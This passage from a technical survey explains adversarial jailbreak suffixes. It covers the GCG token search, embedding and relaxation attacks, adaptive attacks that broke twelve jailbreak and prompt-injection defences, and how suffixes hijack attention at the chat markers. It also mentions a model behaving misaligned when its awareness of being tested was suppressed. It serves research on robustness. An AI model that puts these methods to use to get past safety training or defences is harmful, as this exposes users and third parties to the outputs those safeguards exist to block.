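A single position has only as many alternatives as the vocabulary has tokens, so it is possible that no single token could have produced endless reasoning. In that case, no method of rounding would work. A 20-token suffix has vastly more possible combinations, and GCG has found some that work as jailbreaks. The low success rates of jailbreaks after rounding are therefore at least partly because rounding is a poor way to find working suffixes.

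### How GCG searches among tokens

GCG avoids the problem by only ever swapping one real token for another. The loss that it tries to reduce, as Zou and colleagues define it, is

L = −log p(affirmative prefix | request and suffix),

where the affirmative prefix is an opening such as "Sure, here is". The loss is small when that opening is likely. If token u currently stands at some position in the suffix, the gradient there gives an estimate of the loss after replacing u with any other token v:

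L(v) ≈ L(u) + (e_v − e_u) · ∇L.

Here e_u and e_v are the embeddings of the two tokens, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss at e_u. One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. With 20 positions and 32,000 tokens, there are about 640,000 possible swaps. The program shortlists the swaps with the best estimates, draws a few hundred of them at random, runs the model on each altered prompt and keeps the one with the lowest measured loss. It then repeats the process from the new suffix.

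The estimate is a first-order Taylor expansion, which is accurate only close to the starting point. Its error can grow with the square of the distance, so a step ten times as long can have a hundred times the error. An attacker who changes pixels can keep the step short, but one who swaps tokens has to move the full distance between them, which the vocabulary fixes. If the linear account held over that distance, the estimate would be exact and the program could skip the trial runs.

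A made-up example shows what can go wrong. Let s measure progress along the straight line from the current token (s = 0) to a candidate (s = 1), and suppose that the loss changes along this line by

−s + 2s².

The slope at the start is −1, so judging by the gradient alone, swapping in the candidate should lower the loss by 1. The swap actually raises it by 1. The loss is lowest a quarter of the way to the candidate, at 0.125 below its starting value. An embedding attack can stop there, but a token attack has to either swap in the candidate or keep the current token.

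*GlitchMiner* (2024), a study of tokens that make models malfunction, attributes the errors in GCG's predictions to this distance between tokens and observes that GCG compensates by testing large batches. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out that the ranking is also distorted, because the predicted gain is proportional to the distance to the candidate multiplied by the cosine of the angle between that step and the direction of steepest descent. A token at distance 3 with a cosine of 0.4 scores 1.2, ahead of a token at distance 1 in exactly the best direction, which scores 1. The ranking therefore favours distant tokens, for which the estimate is least reliable.

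The trial runs and the choice of swaps seem to matter at least as much as the gradient. Zou and colleagues counted how often each method made Vicuna produce an exact target string for 100 harmful behaviours. GCG succeeded on 88. AutoPrompt, an earlier method, uses the same gradient and also makes trial runs, but it picks one position in advance and tests replacements only there. It succeeded on 25. PEZ and GBDA, which use gradient descent without such a search, never succeeded. PEZ rounds its vectors to real tokens at every step, much as Zhang and colleagues did at intervals in their third test.

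GCG does not need an exact gradient. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the gradient with a prediction that takes less compute and leaves the rest of GCG unchanged. This is possible because GCG uses the gradient to shortlist swaps but chooses each one by its measured loss, so an imprecise gradient only makes the shortlist worse.

### What relaxation recovers

A relaxation lets the search pass through points that are not tokens while steering it towards points that are. Geisler and colleagues let each position in the suffix hold a mixture of the whole vocabulary:

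input = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_V e_V, with every w at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1.

A real token is the special case in which one weight equals 1. The attack adjusts the weights by gradient descent. After each step it restores them to a valid mixture, which sets many of them to exactly zero, and then pushes the mixture towards fewer tokens. In one example, this cut the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten. The attack also takes the token with the largest weight at each position, runs the model on the resulting text and keeps the best text found so far.

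After 60 seconds per prompt on Vicuna, this method had succeeded on 87 percent of requests, GCG on 83 percent, and GBDA, an earlier relaxation, on 40 percent. Success was judged by searching the responses for refusal phrases. Geisler and colleagues still found it much harder to attack with real text than with mixtures of tokens, and their method sometimes ran for many iterations without finding a better suffix.

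Jacob Chacko and colleagues optimize the vectors freely but add a penalty for straying from the average token embedding, then round them to tokens at the end. They compared this method with four other attacks on the same 200 requests, using the same number of iterations for each. The table gives the percentage of replies that their judges rated considerably harmful. The column for mixtures shows results from their reimplementation of Geisler and colleagues' method.

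| Model | Embedding attack, then rounding | Mixtures of tokens | Penalty, then rounding | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5 | 7 | 31.5 | 10 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14 | 18.5 | 48 | 21 |
| Falcon-7B | 13 | 19 | 45.5 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 24.5 | 38.5 | 60.5 | 45 |
| MPT-7B | 17 | 22.5 | 42 | 42 |

The penalty method did at least as well as GCG on every model and ran about a hundred times faster. Staying near the real embeddings appears to account for much of the gain on Vicuna, where success fell from 48 to 17.5 percent without the penalty. On Llama 2, the method still succeeded on 26.5 percent of requests without the penalty, compared with 5 percent for the plain embedding attack, so most of the gain on that model must have come from other changes to the optimization.

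The table also shows that scores depend heavily on the judge and the budget. The mixture method scores 87 percent on Vicuna in one paper and 18.5 percent in the other. Some successes may not be due to an attack, since weakly trained models answer some harmful requests without one.

### Text attacks that missed known solutions

Before GCG, the weakness of text attacks made safety training look more protective than it was. With up to 30 tokens under the attacker's control, Carlini and colleagues tried to make three models produce toxic phrases of one to three tokens in otherwise harmless conversations. When the attacker's tokens came after the question, ARCA, the stronger of their two text attacks, succeeded 84 percent of the time on GPT-2, which had no chat training. It succeeded 61 percent of the time on a version of LLaMA trained to chat but not to be safe, and 8 percent on Vicuna, which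 had been through safety training. GBDA, the other attack, succeeded 16, 10 and 1 percent of the time on the same models.

The attacks could have failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak. To find out which, the researchers built test cases with known solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token sequences in front of each, and recorded which token GPT-2 produced next. From these they chose tokens that appeared only about once in a million tries. In each test, an attack had to find a sequence of the same length that would produce the rare token. The brute-force search had already found one, so any attack that failed had missed a solution that existed.

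ARCA solved 11.1 percent of the tests and GBDA 3.1 percent. Even with ten times as many tokens, they solved only 30.6 and 9.5 percent. GPT-2 was also the easiest of the three models to attack.

These figures make it possible to estimate how much a failed attack should change anyone's mind. Let π be the probability, before testing, that a model has no successful attack within reach, and let q be the chance that the search would find an attack if one existed. After a failed search, the probability that the model is robust is

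π / (π + (1 − π)(1 − q)).

Here q is the probability that a search finds an attack when one exists. If a model initially has a 50 percent chance of being robust, a failed search with q = 0.111, ARCA's score on GPT-2, raises that chance to 53 percent. With q = 0.95, it would rise to 95 percent. ARCA's chance of success against a safety-trained model could differ from its score on GPT-2, but the calculation shows why its low success rate on Vicuna was weak evidence of robustness.

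Carlini and colleagues got a different result with images. They attacked four early open models that accept pictures as well as text, and standard gradient descent on the pixels produced the chosen toxic text every time on all four. These models convert a picture into vectors of the same kind as token embeddings, so an attack through the picture is an embedding attack that an ordinary user can carry out. The researchers started from random pixels and allowed changes of any size, so the experiment did not test whether imperceptible changes are enough. The changes were still small, averaging between 0.86 and 3.91 in length depending on the model.

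They conjectured from these two results that a better text attack would also break safety-trained language models. GCG, which Carlini and Nasr co-wrote, appeared about a month later and confirmed this. Its 88 exact matches on Vicuna showed that text attacks on the model existed, though they are not directly comparable with ARCA's 8 percent because the targets differed.

### Twelve defences against stronger attackers

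Schwinn and colleagues warned in 2023 that most defences for image classifiers had proved flawed, often when tested with attacks that were already standard when the defence was published. They expected the same with language models. Their example was a defence with a mathematical guarantee, published a month after GCG. The guarantee depended on an assumption about what the attacker would send, and they obtained a harmful reply by breaking that assumption.

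In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used large amounts of computation to test 12 defences against adaptive attacks, which are tailored to the defence they target. Some of the defences target jailbreaks. Others target prompt injections, in which a third party hides instructions in a web page, email or file that the model reads while working for someone else. The papers that introduced these defences had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

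| Kind of defence | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt (3 defences) | over 95% for two, 98% for one |
| Further training on attacks (3 defences) | 96%, 100% and 100% |
| Separate detectors of attacks (4 defences) | over 90% for three, 71% for one |
| Hidden checks on the model's behaviour (2 defences) | 95% for one, success in every case for the other |

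For some defences, Nasr and colleagues also give success rates for fixed, known attacks, and these are much lower. Two of the defences that add instructions had let through as little as 1 percent of the attacks in a standard test set, and one of those that retrain the model had let through 2 percent. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand because automatic judges can be fooled. They followed each defence's original test procedure, so the rates in the table cannot be used to rank the defences. The defended models date from 2025 or earlier, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro among the more capable, and the figures are not estimates for the frontier models of late 2026.

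Most of the automatic successes came from programs that used a language model to propose new text and learned from the results. A gradient-based attack succeeded 96 percent of the time against one defence, but Nasr and colleagues say such attacks are still unreliable for language models and recommend searching directly in text. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a set of scenarios where they could compare the two, the automatic search succeeded in 69 percent, while the participants as a group succeeded in all of them.

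Gradient methods that need little compute break image classifiers' defences far more reliably than people can, which is the reverse of the ranking for language models. Researchers could reasonably treat an image defence that survived a well-designed gradient attack as promising, but a language model's defence can survive every gradient attack and still fail when someone writes a new kind of request. For that reason, Nasr and colleagues hold that no experiment can prove a defence robust, and that it can at best show that a determined attempt to break the defence failed.

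The image theories correctly predicted that vulnerability would persist. They are much less useful for explaining how attackers find the weak points, because discrete text obstructs the search that the linear account describes.

### What success on embeddings implies for text

An embedding attack can succeed on a model even when no equivalent text exists. Testing models through their embeddings, where the search hardly ever fails, may therefore not be better than testing them with text, even if a failed text attack is weak evidence of safety.

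Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved a version of this for steering, which means adding a fixed vector to the activations at every token position. There are finitely many prompts, so the activations they produce at a given layer are isolated points, just as token strings are isolated points among the possible embeddings. If one of these activations is shifted by a random vector, the chance that it lands exactly on another is zero.

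The proof must cover steering vectors that are not random. The refusal direction, for example, is computed from the model's own activations, so it depends on the same weights as the activations it might match. The researchers treat the squared distance between the steered activation and another prompt's activation as a function of the weights. For the usual transformer designs, this function is smooth enough (real-analytic) that it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with probability zero. Finding one setting of the weights where the distance is positive rules out the first case. They also show that when someone constructs a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

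The theorem is about reproducing a steered internal state exactly, which a jailbreak does not require. Many different activations lead to the same reply, so a prompt that gets a model to comply is a jailbreak whether or not it reproduces that state. Mishra and colleagues go further than their proof when they write that no real prompt exhibits the steered behaviour. They have shown that successfully steering a model's activations does not by itself prove that a matching prompt exists. This distinction matters in a case they mention. Anthropic reported that Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but that in one trial 8 percent of its responses were misaligned when researchers steered it to suppress its awareness of being tested. That result shows what the model can do when steered, but not whether any user could put it in that state.

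The results on Llama 2 leave a similar question open. Embedding attacks succeeded on every request, whereas GCG succeeded on 56 percent, according to the figures that Schwinn and colleagues cite. Neither experiment can distinguish requests for which no suffix of that length works from requests for which one exists but GCG failed to find it.

Embedding attacks could still be useful for comparing models if the models that resist them best also resist text attacks best. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 33 open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. It combined six text attacks into one strong attack, which tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. The combined attack took about 29 minutes of compute time per request, compared with about five seconds for an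 embedding attack.

Across model families, the rank correlation between success on embeddings and success of the combined attacker was 0.90, where 1 would mean that both put the models in the same order. Compliance with harmful requests sent without any attack predicted the order even better, with a correlation of 0.94, although most of the models complied with fewer than 5 percent of such requests. The first correlation is what one would expect if both kinds of attack exploit the same weakness. A simpler explanation that also fits the data is that some models have stronger refusal training, which affects how they respond to plain requests, altered embeddings and text attacks alike.

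Embedding attacks did rank the models better with fewer than 50 test requests, because a robust model may not comply with any plain request in so small a sample. They were also better at predicting the combined attacker's actual success rate, as opposed to how the models ranked.

But the resistance they predicted was to six known attacks. Several of the 33 models were trained with Circuit Breakers, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing when it starts to produce harmful text. Later that year, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 defences, including Circuit Breakers, and their adaptive attack succeeded against Circuit Breakers every time.

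## What inserted tokens do to attention

GCG finds suffixes that work but does not show why they work. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so a suffix can't change any activation in the request before it. It can affect only the marker tokens and the reply that follow, and only through attention. An explanation of why suffixes work therefore has to show how a few added tokens can change the output of attention so much.

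### How fast attention can change

Self-attention takes a sequence of vectors x₁, …, xₙ and produces a new vector for each position. For position i, it computes a score for every position j, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses the weights to average the vectors:

s_ij = (Q x_i) · (K x_j) / √k

P_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(s_i1) + … + exp(s_in))

f_i = V (P_i1 x₁ + … + P_in xₙ)

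Training sets the matrices Q, K and V, and k is the number of entries in Q x_i. The middle formula is the softmax. In models that generate text, the sums run only up to position i. Each layer runs several of these computations, called heads, in parallel.

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the largest factor by which f can magnify a change in its input:

Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(X) − f(Y)‖ / ‖X − Y‖.

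If a classifier's score for the right class leads by a margin m, and that margin has Lipschitz constant L, then no input change smaller than m/L can alter the classification. For a given margin, a smaller L therefore guarantees robustness to larger changes. The linear account of image attacks fits this scheme. If we measure a change by its largest coordinate, a linear model's Lipschitz constant is the sum of its absolute weights, so an attacker who can change each coordinate by up to ε can move the score by ε times that sum.

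Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite constant if its inputs can be of any size. The simplest case shows why. Let each x be a single number, let the score be a · x_i · x_j, and set V to 1. If x_i is 0, all its scores are 0 and position i weights every input equally. When x_i moves slightly away from 0, the weights shift towards inputs on one side, and f_i changes at the rate

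a × (variance of the inputs) + 1/n.

With a = 1, this rate is 67 for the inputs −10, 0 and 10, and 6,667 for the inputs −100, 0 and 100. The rate has no upper limit because the variance has none. Kim and colleagues also designed a form of attention, based on distances instead of products, that has a finite constant for inputs of any size. Their bound on that constant grows with the sequence length n, roughly as √n · log n.

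Trained models don't meet the unbounded case, because a normalization step keeps every vector within some radius R before attention reads it. Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, showed that the constant is then finite. For attention that reads only the current and earlier positions, they proved that

Lip(f) ≤ √3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (n + 1) + n),

where A = KᵀQ/√k and the norm of a matrix is the most it can stretch a vector. If everything but n stays the same, the bound grows as √n. An earlier bound, which appears beside this one in the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), contains the factor n(n + 1).

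The proof by Castin and colleagues also shows where the √n can come from. If every position gives nearly all its attention to the same token, moving that token by a distance δ moves each of the n outputs by up to ‖V‖δ. Distances combine as the square root of a sum of squares, so the total movement can reach √n · ‖V‖δ, although no single output has become more sensitive. A chatbot computes the first token of its reply from the output at the last position alone, so growth in the constant doesn't by itself mean that longer prompts make a reply easier to change.

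Castin and colleagues also measured the constant at individual layers, using passages of up to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles. In BERT, an early language model, and in an untrained GPT-2, it grew at about n^(1/4), so a passage four times as long had a constant about 1.4 times as large. On inputs that the researchers built to make the constant as large as possible, it grew at the worst-case rate of √n. In the trained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than √n even on ordinary text. Longer passages in that model seemed to have larger vectors, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds R fixed.

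### Adding a token instead of moving one

All these results compare two sequences of the same length. The distance ‖X − Y‖ compares each vector of X with the vector at the same position in Y, so it is undefined if Y has an extra vector. The theorems therefore don't cover adversarial suffixes, which add new tokens and leave the existing ones unchanged.

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) measured the distance between two texts as the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. They derived a Lipschitz constant in this distance for convolutional classifiers, in which each unit reads a short window of text, and trained classifiers to keep the constant at 1. On news articles, they could guarantee a correct answer for 38.8 percent of the texts after any one edit and for 13.9 percent after any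 two. They believe the method can extend to more complex models. But their bound relies on an inserted character entering only a few windows, whereas every later position in a language model can attend to an inserted token.

Castin and colleagues also compare sequences of different lengths by treating each one as a distribution of points. The resulting bound does not grow with n, but it contains the factor exp(2‖A‖R²). Their measurements on BERT and GPT-2 imply that ‖A‖R² is at least about 100, so the bound is more than 10⁸⁶ times ‖V‖. For attention restricted to earlier positions, they also have to set the distance between two sequences to infinity when their positions don't match, and one extra token is enough to cause a mismatch.

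A simpler option is to compare a prompt that ends in an adversarial suffix with one that ends in a neutral suffix of the same length. The √n Lipschitz bound then applies, but it is too loose to help. Each output is V times an average of vectors of length at most R, so no output can move by more than 2R‖V‖. When ‖A‖R² is 100, the Lipschitz bound is tighter than that limit only if the total change to the input is smaller than about 1.2 percent of R, and replacing a single token usually changes its vector by much more.

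The softmax formula says more about insertions than any of these bounds. Suppose that a prompt has 1,000 tokens with a score of 0 and that an attacker inserts k tokens with a score of s. The inserted tokens' share of the attention is

k · exp(s) / (1,000 + k · exp(s)).

One inserted token with a score of 0 gets 0.1 percent of the attention. One with a score of 7 gets 52 percent, and twenty tokens with a score of 4 each also get 52 percent in total. In a linear model, doubling a change doubles its effect. With attention, raising one token's score from 0 to 3.5 increases its share from 0.1 to 3 percent, and raising it by another 3.5 increases the share to 52 percent.

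To take half the attention in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, k inserted tokens each need a score of ln(1,000/k), which is 3.9 for twenty tokens. In a prompt of a million tokens, twenty would each need a score of 10.8. A long prompt therefore does little to dilute an attack, because the required score grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length.

If a token has a share p of the attention, that share changes at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of the token's score, which is highest when p is one half. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues, 2025) derives a Lipschitz bound that takes this into account. One factor in the bound is largest when a position splits its attention evenly between two tokens, and is close to zero when one token has all the attention or a very large number of tokens share it equally.

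Training may push models towards concentrated attention. *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) describes classifiers trained on sequences in which any single token was enough to identify the label, so a model could have spread its attention evenly. A model with one layer and one head relied on so few tokens that changing one of them could easily reverse its answer. The effect faded with more heads and layers, because different heads concentrated on different tokens.

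A token's influence on a head's output depends on V x_j as well as on its attention weight, so a token with 52 percent of the attention adds almost nothing if V x_j is close to zero. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (2025) uses both to bound how far an attacker's tokens can change the output when the other tokens are fixed. The bound combines the largest share of attention the attacker's tokens could get with the largest contribution any vocabulary item could make. It suits text better than a Lipschitz constant does, because it limits which tokens the attacker can choose instead of how far a vector can move.

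### One example that decides a regression

A theorem about a simplified model shows what can happen when nothing limits a token's contribution. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) studies in-context learning, in which a transformer learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its own weights. The task is regression. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of 20 numbers and y = w · x. The weights w change from one prompt to the next, and the model has to predict y for a final query x_q.

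The theorem concerns a one-layer linear transformer, which has attention without the softmax. Earlier research had shown that such a model, once trained on this task, carries out one step of gradient descent. With M examples, its prediction is

(c/M) · [y₁(x₁ · x_q) + … + y_M(x_M · x_q)],

where training determines the constant c. An attacker who controls one pair controls one term of the sum. Unless the attacker's x is exactly perpendicular to x_q, some choice of y will produce any prediction the attacker wants. Anwar and colleagues proved that this holds at every stage of training, and that the attacker can instead leave y alone and choose x. Their theorem replaces an existing pair, but the same algebra covers an inserted one, with M + 1 in place of M.

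With 40 examples and c = 1, an attacker has to change the label of a typical example by about 9 to move the prediction by 1. That is only about twice the typical size of a label in this task (about 4.5).

Ordinary least squares, the standard method of fitting a linear model, has a similar weakness because its prediction is also a weighted sum of the labels. A single outlier can pull the fitted line as far as its label allows. Anwar and colleagues attribute the linear transformer's weakness to the same cause, since its learned algorithm cannot identify and discard outliers. An average is also sensitive to outliers, so changing one of 40 numbers by 40 moves their average by 1 but hardly moves their median.

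Softmax attention limits this. Its weights add up to 1, so an inserted token can displace the others but cannot contribute more than its own vector V x_j. Anwar and colleagues attacked eight-layer GPT-2-style transformers with softmax attention. They generally had to alter several labels to get the prediction they wanted, but altering the x of a single example was still enough. Attacks computed from the theorem made these models' predictions wrong but did not move them to the chosen value. Standard transformers therefore seem to solve the task by a different algorithm, which has weaknesses that the theorem does not describe.

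Anwar and colleagues found no consistent gain in robustness from adding layers. Longer prompts helped when the attacker could alter a fixed number of examples, but not a fixed proportion.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification* that deeper linear transformers are more robust, but against an attacker with less freedom. The attacker can add only correctly labelled examples that lie on the boundary between two classes and have the opposite label to the query. In their analysis, each layer performs one step of gradient descent, and a deeper model takes finer steps that misleading examples disturb less.

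They illustrate this with GPT-2, which correctly names tennis as Rafael Nadal's best sport. When they repeated the true statement that Nadal is not good at basketball, the 12-layer version changed its answer to basketball after two repetitions, the 24-layer version after eight, and the 36-layer version after 11. The deeper versions are also wider, so the comparison doesn't isolate depth. Finer steps may help little against Anwar and colleagues' attacker, who can choose an example of any size.

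### What successful suffixes do inside a model

Real suffixes are made of ordinary tokens, whose vectors have limited size, and they act on models with many layers. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) traced the effects of such suffixes in Gemma-2-2B, a small open chatbot from Google. They used GCG to produce 1,200 suffixes, optimizing each for a single harmful request. They then tried them on 741 requests and had a classifier grade the replies. Most suffixes worked on more than 2 percent of the requests, and the best worked on 20 to 60 percent.

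To trace how a suffix affects the reply, the researchers took 1,000 successful attacks and blocked one group of later tokens at a time from attending to the suffix. This method, called attention knockout, sets the relevant attention scores to minus infinity in every layer. The attacks consistently failed when the marker tokens were blocked, but failed only occasionally when the opening words of the reply were blocked.

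A suffix has some effect at the marker tokens beyond making the model begin its reply with agreement. Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote the affirmative prefix into the reply themselves and repeated the knockout. For most suffixes, cutting the link to the marker tokens still made over 60 percent of the attacks fail.

They also tested whether changing the attention outputs at the marker tokens is enough to cause a jailbreak. They formed 300 pairs of prompts, where both prompts in a pair contained the same request but one had a successful suffix and the other a failed one. During the run on the failed prompt, they replaced ("patched") the attention outputs at the marker tokens with those from the successful run. The model then complied in most cases. Patching the first few tokens of the reply as well raised the success rate slightly. The patched outputs combine contributions from every earlier token,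 so this experiment doesn't isolate the suffix's effect, but the knockouts show that the state of the marker tokens depends on the suffix.

To measure that dependence, Ben-Tov and colleagues used the fact that the attention output at a position is a sum of contributions from the tokens it attends to. Let y be the whole output at the last marker token in some layer, and let y_T be the part that comes from a group of tokens T. The dominance score of T is

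D_T = (y_T · y) / ‖y‖².

The groups' scores add up to 1. For example, if y is (2, 0), and the suffix contributes (1.8, 0.5) while the request contributes (0.2, −0.5), the suffix has a score of 0.9 and the request has a score of 0.1.

In one successful attack that the researchers plotted layer by layer, the request's influence started to fade after the seventh layer, and the suffix dominated after the fifteenth. They then averaged the scores over the upper half of the layers for 30 harmful requests and compared GCG suffixes with other added text, including random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and a handwritten jailbreak. GCG suffixes scored over 1.5 times as high as any of these. Since handwritten jailbreaks can also succeed, extreme dominance is typical of GCG suffixes, but not every jailbreak needs it.

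### Why some suffixes work on many requests

The researchers used GCG to optimize each suffix for one request, so the optimization didn't directly favor suffixes that work on other requests. Dominance could explain why they still do. If the state of the marker tokens depends mostly on the suffix and only slightly on the request, the same suffix should produce much the same state for any request.

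A simple model shows how this would turn moderate differences in suffix strength into large differences in universality, meaning the share of requests on which a suffix works. Suppose that each request pushes the model towards refusal with a strength drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a suffix pushes the other way with the same strength every time. A suffix of strength 4 would then overcome 16 percent of the requests, one of strength 5 would overcome half, and one of strength 6 would overcome 84 percent.

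To test the link, Ben-Tov and colleagues compared 350 suffixes, averaging the dominance of each over 30 requests. The rank correlation between dominance and universality was highest in layer 20, at 0.55, and there was no correlation in the first and last layers. Even in layer 20, dominance accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation in the suffixes' universality ranks. The relationship also held among attempts the model refused, so dominance is not high merely because the model is about to comply.

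Changing the amount of attention provides stronger evidence than a correlation. Searching for suffixes that also attracted more attention from the marker tokens raised average universality from 11 to 21 percent on Gemma-2-2B, from 2 to 9 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 35 to 39 percent on the small Qwen2.5 model.

They also did the reverse, weakening the contributions from the user's text to the marker tokens while a model was running. They shrank the 1 percent with the highest attention weights to a tenth of their size. This reduced the success rate on a set of difficult GCG prompts from 60 percent to 9 percent on Gemma-2-2B, 16 percent on Qwen2.5 and 24 percent on Llama-3.1-8B, which shows that the suffixes depend on a small number of very strong contributions. Scores on ordinary tasks fell by at most about 2 percentage points. The researchers had made the suffixes for the unmodified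 models, so these figures don't show how well the method would defend against an attacker who adapted to it.

The explanation must also account for how these models still answer the request, which they could not do if they had lost all information about it. The suffix probably displaces the request only at the marker tokens. The request's own activations are unchanged, and each token of the reply can attend to them directly. Marker-token activations that barely reflect the request could then lead the model to comply, and it could still write an answer to the request.

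Dominance also measures only the size of a suffix's contribution, and Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open its direction. In the simple model above, a strong push towards refusal would be as dominant as a strong push away from it.

### Attention sinks and the refusal direction

Some tokens, called attention sinks, attract a large share of attention whatever they mean. The first token of a text is the usual example. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so it has to attend to something even when it has nothing useful to add. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that softmax models need sinks for certain tasks in which the output depends on a trigger token. Part of the proof is that a token receiving this attention must contribute a small vector, so that attending to it has little effect.

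*LLM Jailbreaks Exploit Attention Sinks*, a workshop paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, found that the tokens of adversarial suffixes tend to become attention sinks. Amplifying the influence of these sinks raised attack success by up to 276 percent, and damping it lowered success by up to 84 percent. Both figures are relative changes. A 276 percent increase multiplies the success rate by 3.76, so that rate must have started below 27 percent.

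The study also reports that the sink tokens' contributions lie along the refusal direction and reduce the model's activation along it a little more in each layer. This fits the idea that a universal suffix pushes against refusal with similar strength on every request. These sinks therefore differ from the idle ones in the proof, because their contributions change the reply.

Other research confirms that some sinks behave differently from the first token (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*). Sinks often coincide with extreme values in a few entries of a token's activation, but Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, conclude that this overlap is largely a by-product of transformer design. Finding that a suffix token is a sink therefore doesn't establish what it does to the reply, so the experiments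 that amplify and damp its influence are stronger evidence.

The position of the adversarial tokens matters too. *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) placed tokens found by GCG before the request instead of after it. When these attacks succeeded on a Llama model, most layers still gave more attention to the request than to the adversarial tokens, though earlier layers gave the adversarial tokens more attention than later layers did.

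This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a jailbreak has to capture attention just before the reply, but the order in which models process tokens can explain it. Every token of the request can attend to a prefix, so a prefix can alter the request's activations. The marker tokens may then attend mainly to the request and still pick up the prefix's effect. A suffix cannot work this way because the request's tokens cannot attend to tokens that come after them. Attention hijacking at the marker tokens may therefore be the mechanism that GCG finds when its tokens have to follow the request.

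### What the smoothness bounds predict

The Lipschitz results are consistent with these attacks but don't predict them. Castin and colleagues' bound depends on the layer's matrices, the radius R and the length n. For a given model, the bound is therefore the same for a suffix of random words as for a suffix of equal length that works on 60 percent of requests. It can't explain why one suffix is more universal than another, or why GCG's suffixes take over the marker tokens when other added text does not.

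A bound that depends on the particular prompt can distinguish between suffixes, but it may rank them in the wrong order. In the bound of Yudin and colleagues, the softmax factor shrinks as attention concentrates on a single token. A prompt in which one suffix token receives nearly all the attention could therefore look very stable. Small changes to that prompt would have little effect on the attention weights, so the model would keep complying.

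The bounds are more useful for setting an upper limit on how much an attacker can control. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) used the Lipschitz property to study what text or vectors placed before an input can make a transformer memorize. They proved that the number of input–output pairs can grow at most in proportion to the length of the added prompt, and that a limit remains however long the prompt becomes. The first result is consistent with Fort's scaling law, but neither the law nor these limits help identify which short suffixes will succeed.

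## Whether meaningless suffixes carry features the model learned from data

Attention explains how a few added tokens can control the start of a reply, but not why those particular tokens push the model towards compliance. Ilyas and colleagues found that a classifier could learn real categories from photographs that looked mislabelled. On their feature account, the gibberish would work because it contains patterns that accompany compliant replies in the model's training text.

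The idea that meaningless suffixes carry learned features combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the suffixes have structure, meaning that they differ from random strings in some regular way. The second is that this structure is predictive, meaning that in the training data the pattern tends to occur with the output it causes. Suffixes can have structure that isn't predictive. Suppose a token in the vocabulary never appeared in training, so its embedding is still close to its random starting values, and those values happen to push activations away from refusal. Every search would find that token and the suffixes would look highly structured, but the model would have learned nothing about the token from data.

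### What a copy of the image experiment would need

For jailbreaks, the two labels would be complying and refusing. Researchers would take harmful requests, add suffixes that make an existing chatbot comply, and pair them with compliant replies. They would also pair harmless requests with refusals, after adding suffixes that make the chatbot refuse. They would then use only these pairs to train a model that had never learned to refuse, and test it on harmful and harmless requests without suffixes. The readable text in the pairs would train the model to answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. If it instead refused mainly the harmful ones, it must have learned that from the suffixes.

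This is harder to do with text than with photographs. A perturbation covers the whole picture, but a suffix occupies only the end of the prompt, so the new model could learn to use only that part and learn nothing that applies to prompts without a suffix. Researchers would also have to train the new model from scratch, or at least start with one that hasn't learned about harm, because a pretrained model may already have the relevant features and need only a few examples to connect them to a label. They would also have to exclude words that are meaningful to people, because if a suffix that causes refusals contains the word "weapon", the model can learn from a feature that people use too.

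None of the studies below ran this experiment. Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, but they kept the correct answers. They searched for noise-like strings that two chatbots could translate back into a given sentence. The search resembles GCG and starts from the sentence's own words, shuffled and padded with exclamation marks.

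They rewrote the instructions in LIMA, a set of 1,000 instructions with carefully written answers, and fine-tuned three base models on the result. For comparison, they fine-tuned the base models on shortened versions of the original instructions, on empty instructions and on random tokens. The table gives the average percentage score on MixEval, a set of questions in ordinary language.

| Model | Original | Noise-like | Empty | Random |
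|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.7 | 54.7 | 51.6 | 49.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.5 | 60.5 | 58.2 | 52.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 76.0 | 74.8 | 63.1 | 62.7 |

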